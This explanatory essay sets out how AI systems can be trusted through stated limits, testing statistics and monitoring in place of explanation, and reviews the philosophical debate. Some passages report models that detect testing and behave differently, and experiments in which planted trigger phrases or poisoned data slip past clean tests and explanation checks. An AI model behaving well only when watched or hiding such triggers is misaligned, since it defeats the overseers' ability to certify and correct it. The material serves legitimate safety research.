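# Bounding, characterising and monitoring AI systems as an alternative to explaining them

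## What the three steps are, and what testing can show

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from examples. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, which produce a network of millions or billions of numerical weights that no one can read as a programmer reads code. Hospitals, carmakers, banks and software companies still have to decide whether to rely on such systems. They can seek an explanation of why a system produced an output, drawn from its inner workings or from a simpler model fitted to it. Alternatively, they can take three steps that do not require examining the inner workings. Bounding means stating the inputs, settings, users and tasks for which people may use the system, and where possible preventing it from acting outside them. Characterisation means measuring how often, where and how badly it fails inside those limits. Monitoring means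 collecting evidence during use to detect failures and changes.

The stated limits make up the system's operating envelope. Car and aircraft engineers call it an operational design domain and define it by conditions such as road type, weather or altitude. Medical regulators use the term "intended use" for the purpose, users and patients for which they authorise a product.

A bottling plant, for example, might install a camera and a trained network to pick out cracked bottles. The plant would bound the system by restricting it to clear half-litre bottles, on one conveyor, at one speed, under one lamp. To characterise it, staff would run 10,000 bottles past the camera, inspect every one by hand and count the network's mistakes. To monitor it, they would record the lamp's brightness and the share of bottles flagged each hour, and count the broken bottles that shops return.

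No one at the plant ever learns why the network flagged one bottle and passed the next. An engineer with an explanation might know that the network responds to thin bright lines near the neck, and might foresee trouble with a new label that has a silver edge. Without an explanation, the plant discovers the problem only when the silver labels arrive, and only if its monitoring is good enough. Philosophers disagree about whether the three steps are a sound basis for trust without an explanation. The dispute depends partly on how much each step can establish, which is an easier question to answer.

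The approach departs from older practice in safety engineering. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that the people who build and certify flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems have traditionally needed a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler "guards", ideally ones that engineers can verify by conventional means.

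### Stated limits and enforced limits

Even if the manual restricts the camera to clear bottles, the night shift can still run green ones through. To enforce the limit, the plant needs a device that detects green bottles and stops the belt. A cheap colour sensor can do this, but enforcement is harder when the limit concerns something that only another learned system can detect.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but checking for fog or rain takes computer vision. If the vision component makes mistakes, the guard that checks these conditions will sometimes classify the car as inside its domain when it is not. The guard therefore has its own error rate, which somebody has to measure.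 Bloomfield and Rushby face the same difficulty because many of their guards need to perceive the surroundings, and they accept that this makes some trust in learned components unavoidable.

Staying inside the limits does not guarantee familiar inputs either. Roads and hospitals are what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or new diseases turn up within the stated domain. A detector for novel objects helps only partly, because a network tends to learn only the features its training task required, and the detector can miss a new object that differs in other ways.

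### Error rates and what they cover

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test bottles have cracks. The network flags 90 of them and also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound bottles. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of negative cases it lets pass, is 98%.

Neither figure is the probability that a flagged bottle is cracked. Of the 288 flagged bottles, only 90 have cracks, or 31%. If a better supplier lowers the base rate of cracks (how common they are among all bottles) from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the same network will produce about 9 correct flags and 200 false ones per 10,000 bottles, so only about 4% of its flags will be right.

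Most such systems produce a score, and people choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more cracks but raises more false alarms. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a plant manager cannot tell from it how many cracked bottles will get through at the threshold in use.

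All these numbers hold for conditions like those of the test. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions of one test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across a wider population of questions. That population includes only questions similar to those in the test, and generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of it. NIST analysed 22 large language models on three common benchmarks and found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

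An error rate also doesn't explain why a system succeeds or fails. The National Academies describe an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs but turned out to be relying on snow in the background. Such a classifier scores well on test photographs that also show bears in snow. The score is accurate for those photographs, but it doesn't reveal that the classifier may mistake a dog in snow for a bear. Testers can find this fault by using photographs of dogs in snow, but only if they think to try them.

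### The rule of three

The best result a test can give is no failures at all, and a short calculation shows what that is worth. Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one use. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

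p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the formula the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. For AI models, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that requiring 299 harmless answers in a row is enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5% if its harm rate is 1%.

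A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can thus exclude, at this standard, failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day at the same volume, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true rate may well be far lower, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on this kind of record, warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. It recommends a candid estimate that uses all the available information and states its uncertainty.

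A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when the failure is rare. Kaur uses 520 test prompts to compare a risky model with one that is half as risky. If the risky model does harm once in 100 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. If it does harm once in 1,000 prompts, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

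Fewer tests can provide more evidence if each one better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that attack fails once, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

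The pattern of use matters as well as the volume. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, could complete a dangerous task. Testers commonly split the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 tries is at most 1 in 100. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 tries.

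### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires independent tests. Three thousand photographs of the same 30 bottles are closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, so the bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%. The same problem arises with a thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot. Hidden common causes also violate independence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imagine a two-step task in which a hidden condition, present in a fraction r of all campaigns, makes every attempt succeed. If r is 1 in 100, treating the steps as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

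Tests must also resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. The National Academies describe three ways in which the data used to develop a system can differ from what it meets later. The data may cover part of the operating domain thinly, they may come from a simulator, or the mix of cases may change. A change in the mix does harm because training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases. A medical imaging system developed at a university hospital may then do worse among military veterans or rural patients, if cases that were rare at the hospital are common among them. Testing on a sample with the original mix would not reveal the problem. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), so they may behave differently in use.

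A sample that matched use on the day of the test can stop matching it later. This is called drift, a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes old measurements unreliable. At the bottling plant, the inputs would change if a new supplier's glass were slightly cloudier. The relationship between inputs and outcomes would change if the plant began filling its bottles at higher pressure, so that a previously harmless scratch now led to a burst, though the pictures would look the same as before.

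Finally, the system in use must be the system that passed the tests. Updates and repairs both break this condition. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A developer who finds one failure in 3,000 tests, corrects it and then reports no failures on the same 3,000 tests therefore cannot claim the bound of 1 in 1,000.

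All of this depends on recognising failures, since a person or program has to judge whether each answer is correct. This is a small worry with cracked bottles, where a second look settles the matter, but a large one when an expert needs an hour to check an answer.

### Very low failure rates

Software engineers reached the limits of testing long before today's AI. In the early 1990s, regulators were asking for some aircraft systems to have a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini.

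In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how long it would take to confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission by running the system and watching for failures. Assuming a constant failure rate, they put the mean time to failure at about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would therefore take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten.

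They then examined engineers' proposed ways around the problem. One was to find and remove bugs, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one program, the trend fitted to real failure data implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one.

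Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough in a particular system would take as much testing as its makers had hoped to avoid.

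Littlewood and Strigini arrived at the same place from another direction. They asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, again including a constant failure rate, the chance of a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of running a million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion hours without failure.

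Neither result sets a fixed limit. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that run quickly under test. A system that takes one input a day in service, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could in theory meet their standard after about 1.3 years of testing. The number of tests has to be judged against the number of uses, so a chatbot with millions of users is hard to test enough, even if each test costs little. Driverless cars have the same problem, measured in miles. Looking back on their work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the hard numerical limits that others had read into it but said its basic message still held. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judging of answers could be trusted.

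Yet airliners do get certified, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to what engineers know before testing starts. If careful design and review justify 95% confidence that a system contains no dangerous faults, then after n failure-free hours of testing, engineers can expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, the same testing gives only even odds of another n failure-free hours. Manufacturers can also work in stages, testing enough to cover the small fleet in its first year and then counting each failure-free year of service as evidence for the next.

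Much of that credit depends on understanding the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned components qualify for it. Without an explanation of the system, the same clean test record supports a weaker claim. Makers of such systems can still release them gradually, but a period of service without reported failures counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed the failures.

### What monitoring can see

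Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort the monitoring of AI systems into six kinds. Two are easy to confuse. Operational monitoring checks whether the service keeps running consistently across its infrastructure, and functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. Most organisations that run software already know how to do operational monitoring. To monitor functionality, they can watch the system's inputs, its outputs, or what happens afterwards, but each method misses different problems.

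| What the bottling plant records | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime: is the camera running and keeping pace? | Breakdowns and delays | Wrong answers given on time |
| Inputs: brightness, glass colour, bottle shape | A failing lamp, a new supplier | Features that nobody measures; a change in which scratches matter |
| Outputs: share of bottles flagged | A sudden rise or fall in flags | Extra misses that extra false alarms offset |
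| Outcomes: broken bottles in shops | Actual failures | Breakages that nobody reports; anything recent |

Outcomes are closest to what matters at the plant, but they are known last, after the bottle has burst. In some uses they are never known. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Uptime is the easiest of the four to record and the least informative about quality. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) uses the term "silent degradation" for a system that keeps returning answers on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. Its example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new segment of customers. Every application is scored on time and every availability indicator stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Drift alone is enough to cause this, even if nothing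 in the model breaks.

Faults in the infrastructure around a model can have the same effect. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the company's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one of the bugs affected a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September. The service kept running, and users began to complain in early August, which gave Anthropic an outcome signal. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, those first reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and the company opened an investigation only when they grew more frequent and persistent late in the month. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company conceded the problems had gone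 unnoticed internally for too long.

Information from monitoring often does not reach the right company. The maker of a model may not know how people use it unless the firm that built a product on it monitors that use and reports it. Rao and colleagues found that privacy promises to customers can prevent the firm from doing so. Participants in their workshops also complained about a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and uncertainty about what to do when an anomaly appears. To reduce that uncertainty for the credit model, Shelby suggests deciding in advance how badly calibrated the scores may become before the service counts as having failed, even if it never went down.

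## The argument for validated scope in place of explanation, and its critics

Even if the bottling plant has carried out all three steps well, the manager still has to decide whether that is enough to trust a network that no one can explain. Philosophers have debated this question mostly in medicine, where mistakes do more harm and doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understands.

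### Knowing that a treatment works before knowing why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people who demand explanations from medical AI expect more of it than medicine can usually provide. He traces the demand to a view of expertise that goes back to the ancient Greeks and fits some fields well. Structural engineers, for example, know how materials behave under load, so they can predict whether a bridge will stand, explain why, and say which parts of the design a client may change. But London points out that Aristotle also described people with experience and no theory, who often did better than people with theory alone. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy can feed a patient better than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

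Doctors often prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although how it works remains uncertain.

Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would help prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Another theory, about how drugs act, led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, which also harmed patients. In London's view, relying on such theories made it harder to check whether the treatments worked. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, which suggests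 that a good theory does little to guarantee a drug's success.

Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. A clinician adjusting treatment for an older patient with several illnesses often relies on associations built up over years of practice, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. The clinician can give reasons afterwards, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision.

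London concludes that accuracy relative to the available alternatives should be a central concern. If a readable model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one finds 95, a health service that insists on the readable one will miss 500 more cancers in every 10,000. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits offset the loss.

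London's proposal amounts to bounding, characterising and monitoring each system, because accuracy alone does not make a system fit for use. London wants regulators to limit each system to specific tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should use data from varied real settings to explore the "windows of operation" outside which accuracy breaks down. Before clinical use, they should compare the system with standard care in prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. London cites a trial of an eye-screening system, discussed in the section on retinal screening. Once a system is in use, hospitals should keep rechecking its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

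The argument applies only where knowledge of causes is patchy, so a bridge engineer must still explain a design. It also assumes that the testing happens. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) largely agree with London in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, but they report that most medical AI devices had reached the US market by showing only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison with a well-tested drug does little to support such devices.

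### Envelopment

London's proposal leaves open how narrow the limits should be. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had borrowed the idea of an envelope from robotics, where it means the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher succeeds because its makers built a closed box around a simple machine. A humanoid robot washing dishes at a kitchen sink would keep meeting new situations, and might scour a non-stick pan or wash a tablet computer it mistook for a plate.

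Floridi used envelopment to explain when machines succeed, and *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turns it into a test of when people may use them. To build an envelope, people must know five things about a system: its training data, its inputs, its function, its possible outputs and its boundaries, meaning the range of situations it will meet. Function and outputs can differ. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, while its outputs are every turn, acceleration and braking. Boundaries also differ from inputs. A robot vacuum cleaner's boundaries are one floor of a home, which its owner can check for hazards, and its inputs are whatever its sensors register there.

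A program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign does well on this test, and Robbins sees no need to know how it classifies them. Knowing what data it was trained on still matters. If the training photographs came mostly from fair-skinned patients, a clinic should not use the program on darker skin without first testing it there.

The paper's fullest example is Cortis, software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It takes in the call audio and outputs true or false, so people can work through every outcome in advance. A correct "true" may save a life, and a wrong one sends an ambulance unnecessarily. A correct "false" changes nothing. A wrong "false" is the worst result, but Robbins argues that the caller is no worse off than without the software.

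That last step holds only if operators ignore a "false" output. An operator who would have suspected cardiac arrest, but relaxes because the software has not raised an alarm, does worse than without the software. Finding out how often this happens requires measuring the operators and the software together, because a list of possible outputs does not show it.

Driverless cars fail the test, according to Robbins. Their inputs include every combination of weather, traffic and pedestrians on almost any road, and their outputs can kill. A true envelope would need roads that send signals to the cars and have no cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers. Robbins concludes that if such roads are too difficult to build, using the cars is unethical. Under London's approach, the test would be whether the cars crash less often than the people who would otherwise be driving. Robotaxi companies have since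 taken a middle course by restricting their cars to chosen areas, where they share the streets with everyone else. The results are covered in the section on Waymo.

Robbins also accepts that the test would exclude general AI, a machine expected to do many tasks, with varied outputs and unlimited inputs. He did not see this as a problem, because he thought such machines were "not even on the horizon" and compared discussing their ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. That judgement is now outdated, since chatbots accept almost any text and carry out tasks that their makers never listed. Whether or not they count as general AI, they have the features that the test rules out, so anyone who applied it strictly would have to forbid them.

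A more useful example from the paper is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It can only output legal moves, so no input can make it do harm. A company can similarly restrict a chatbot to choosing one of five labels for each customer's email. Customers can still write anything, but the worst direct result is a wrong label. The company loses that protection once it lets the chatbot write replies or issue refunds.

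### Envelopes in a government office

The Danish Business Authority, which keeps a register of about 809,000 companies, had arrived at similar methods without drawing on the philosophers. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) studied eight of its AI projects in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, using interviews, documents and one researcher's field notes. The agency wanted the accuracy of models such as neural networks, but as a public body it also had to justify its decisions.

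One of the agency's models checked whether documents carried a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the picture as a signed document. It had been trained only on documents, but the agency had not stated that its use was limited to them. After the test, staff added a filter that rejects images of anything other than paper documents.

The agency also decided against models that keep learning from new data during use. Staff train a model to a certain level, then leave it unchanged until they retrain it, so the model in use between retrainings is the one they assessed. Case workers, the officials who handle companies' filings, can adjust the thresholds of some models. They can also "mute" a model whose output has stopped being useful, and the technical staff then take it down and retrain it.

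These officials also solved the problem of giving reasons for the signature model's decisions. When a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker has looked at the page and can say that nobody signed it, without having to describe a neural network. This works because anyone can see that a signature is missing. Nobody in the office could verify a forecast that a company will go bankrupt until the company failed or survived, so the official would be passing on an unverified judgement.

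The study by Asatiani and colleagues could not follow long-term effects. It covers one agency, which provided half the funding for the researcher who kept the field notes. Asatiani and colleagues also warn managers not to treat an envelope as an excuse for opacity. For many problems, several different models are about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. If so, the trade-off between accuracy and readability in London's argument disappears.

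### Explanations fitted after the fact

When no readable model is good enough, engineers often keep the opaque one and add an explanation. Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from explainable AI, two things people tend to confuse. In an interpretable model, people can read the function that makes the decision, such as a short set of rules or a weighted sum. Explainable AI, as engineers usually use the term, leaves the decision to a black box and trains a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. People then read the second model as an account of the first.

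The second model can only approximate the black box, since a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. At the bottling plant, the second model might attribute a flag to a bright line near the neck when the network had responded to a bubble in the glass. If cracked bottles usually have both, the two models will agree on nearly every bottle even though the stated reason is wrong. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that investigators who trust the imitation after an accident may look for the cause in the wrong place.

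*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) concentrates on decisions about individual patients. Many explanations of medical images are heat maps, which colour the regions that most affected the output. A heat map may highlight the kidney in a scan, but the doctor cannot tell whether the network recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that seven common methods did worse than human experts at locating ten conditions that doctors diagnose from X-rays. Instead of explanations for each patient, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere.

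These criticisms do not apply to models that people can read directly, and they are weaker for some kinds of data than for others. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, concede the point about images but note that an entry in a health record, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level and weight, a doctor can at least ask whether those measurements should matter.

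### The pneumonia model

A model of the risk of dying from pneumonia has become the standard example for both sides. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network, though more accurate than the alternatives, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Doctors would find this alarming, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The predicted risk was lower because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive.

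In an invented example, 10% of all pneumonia patients die, while asthmatics die at a rate of 20% with ordinary care and 5% in intensive care. A model trained on records from hospitals that give asthmatics intensive care will correctly learn the 5% figure. If a hospital uses that figure to decide who can safely go home, it will treat asthmatics as low-risk and withdraw their intensive care, and their death rate will rise towards 20%. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in those records also received intensive care.

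Critics of black boxes conclude that only a readable model could have exposed the fault. Another program had learned readable rules from the same records, and one of these rules did expose the pattern by linking asthma to lower risk. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but more transparent model that let them adjust the weight given to asthma.

London replies that the network was not at fault, because it correctly predicted who was most likely to die under existing practice. A hospital could use those predictions to find groups of patients who might need more care. Deciding whom to treat less intensively is a causal question, and nobody had validated the model for it. Correcting the weight for asthma would leave other distortions in place, because every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment that the records do not fully describe. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they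 already knew it was wrong, and they would be less likely to notice a similar rule about a condition they understood less well.

London is right about the model's proper use, but the critics have a point about how such problems are discovered. To restrict a model to validated decisions, someone first has to realise that predicting deaths and choosing whom to send home are different tasks. Knowing how the hospitals produced their data would have been enough, and Robbins also requires this kind of knowledge about training data. In practice, people noticed the problem by reading a rule in a readable model, before any patient was harmed. A prospective trial of sending patients home might have found it too, but only after some asthmatics had gone without intensive care, and only if the trial included enough of them. A hospital could use readable models to search its data for surprises, then test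 whichever model it chooses on the decision it wants to make.

### Reasons owed to patients and citizens

Even when a system is accurate, a person refused a loan by a bank or barred from flying by a government can reasonably ask why, and Robbins thinks it unacceptable to leave them without an answer. He would keep opaque systems out of such decisions rather than follow the usual approach of trying to make them explainable. The section on the EU AI Act covers whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation.

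Babic and colleagues make a similar exception within medicine. They imagine a system that predicts how badly patients' kidneys are damaged, to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. When patients compete for scarce treatment, fairness requires rules that people can inspect beforehand, so the hospital should use an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate. An explanation fitted afterwards to a black box would not be enough, because the reason given to a patient who was refused a machine might have played no part in the decision.

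Explanations can matter in diagnosis too, even though whether a mole is malignant does not depend on what anyone deserves. Patients have to choose between treatments, and a doctor who can only report what the computer recommended gives them little basis for choosing. The comparison with lithium is weaker here than it appears. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but does know which facts about the patient led to the prescription, and can check whether the trials included people of the same age with the same illness. A doctor given an opaque recommendation may not know which facts led to it or whether the system was tested on similar patients.

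Doctors can close part of this gap without an explanation of how the system works. If the system only suggests a possibility that the doctor then confirms independently, the doctor can give the patient ordinary medical reasons, just as the Danish case worker can point to the missing signature. The gap remains when the system detects something that no doctor can see, which is where it is most valuable.

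### Catching errors and keeping control

Cinà and colleagues argue that clinicians need explanations to notice when a system has gone wrong. A doctor who sees that a prediction depends on an implausible measurement can disregard it and report the problem, and several such reports might reveal a fault that affects many patients. Cinà and colleagues also claim, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before any trial because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. Since trials are slow and expensive, such screening would be worthwhile even if many of the explanations were imperfect.

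The opposing worry is that explanations make errors harder to catch. People prefer explanations that confirm what they already believe, and Babic and colleagues expect simple, convincing explanations to make people overconfident. Cinà and colleagues reply that researchers also misuse statistical significance tests, and that this is a reason to train researchers better rather than abandon the tests.

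Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers can give one group of doctors a system's predictions alone and another group the predictions with explanations, then count each group's mistakes. A slightly less accurate model might lead to better care if doctors understood when to overrule it. That result would be consistent with London's standard, which requires trials that measure patient outcomes. This approach also fits Grote's position in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem insofar as it stops a model from working in new settings or harms the decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

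Cinà and colleagues raise the broader concern that even rigorous clinical validation cannot by itself prevent people from losing control of AI, and that clinicians could end up merely carrying out interventions that someone else has proved effective. They also reject the analogy with drugs. A lithium tablet is the same substance in the pharmacy as it was in the trial, whereas AI can spread quickly and become less reliable when its inputs change. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operators need to understand how the machines can fail, and AI may need the same restriction.

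Some forms of control require no explanation. The Danish case workers could mute a model just because its output was no longer useful. But this depended on their still knowing how to judge the output, and an office that stopped using that skill would eventually lose it. Explanations would not necessarily preserve the skill either, because staff might learn to accept them as readily as they had accepted predictions. The most capable general systems might behave well only while someone is testing them, and the section on an AI agent in a UK cyber test covers the dispute over interpretability for such systems.

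### A theorem about testing predictions

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) gives the critics a mathematical argument. It proves that two models can get identical results on every test of a certain kind even though only one of them is reliable.

The proof constructs such a pair. Take a model that computes a score s(x) from its inputs x and turns the score into a decision. Add one more input, v, which is zero in every case that the testers could draw. The first model ignores v. The second gives it a large weight W, so that its score is

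s′(x) = s(x) + W × v

While v is zero, the two models give the same scores and make the same decisions, so no measure of accuracy, confidence or calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) can distinguish them. In use, v sometimes equals 1, which shifts the second model's score by W and changes some of its decisions. Someone who could read the weights would have seen W from the beginning. In a simulation with made-up data, both models passed the same tests, but the second model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41% once v became active.

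The unused input stands for real dangers, such as a secret phrase that an attacker might train a model to respond to, or a sensor that might stay silent except in emergencies. The paper also proves a version in which v varies slightly during testing. The test results then differ a little, and the difference shrinks towards zero as v varies less.

The theorem covers any measure calculated from the inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs on the kind of data that testers used before release. It does not cover deliberately setting v to 1 and watching the answer change. A tester can do this without access to the model's weights, and it is easy with a dozen numerical inputs, but with text the tester would have to guess the secret phrase. The theorem also does not cover monitoring, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, because evidence collected in use comes from different data.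 If the operator could guarantee that v stays at zero, the two models would never behave differently.

The result is a strong argument against relying on a test score alone. London and Robbins do not propose this, since both want limits on use as well as tests. The result also shows that when a limit fails unnoticed, the earlier measurements provide no information about the new cases. The paper's practical conclusion is that outsiders who cannot see inside a model cannot certify it against this kind of fault before release. This conclusion holds for outsiders who test only on ordinary data.

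The paper's experiments provide mixed evidence on whether checking explanations would catch the fault. In one, an attacker plants a rare cue in the training data of a program that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. The attacker can eventually make the program misjudge 88% of chosen messages, up from 28%, while its measured accuracy improves from 73% to 89%. A measure of how far the program's explanations have shifted rises from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack gets stronger, which is a warning sign. But 0.18 is still below the paper's limit of 0.20, so a tester who applied that limit would have approved the program.

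The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a trigger phrase planted during training. The phrase worked almost every time, but tests on clean text showed nothing unusual. The explanation check also showed nothing, because it too ran on text without the phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their method. An explanation of how a model handles ordinary inputs can miss a hidden response to an unusual one, just as an ordinary test can. To guard against a planted phrase, developers would do better to control who can add to the training data, which is the first item on Robbins's list.

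## Aircraft collision avoidance: limits that can be proved

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, so the two models in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem could pass the same tests and still behave differently in use. When a network takes only a few numbers as inputs, engineers can sometimes state a range for each number and use a program called a verifier to prove that the network behaves as required for every input in those ranges. The verifier uses the network's weights, but it returns a proof or a counterexample, not an explanation of why the network works. Researchers developed much of this method on networks meant to keep drones from colliding.

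### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The choice depends on seven values: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

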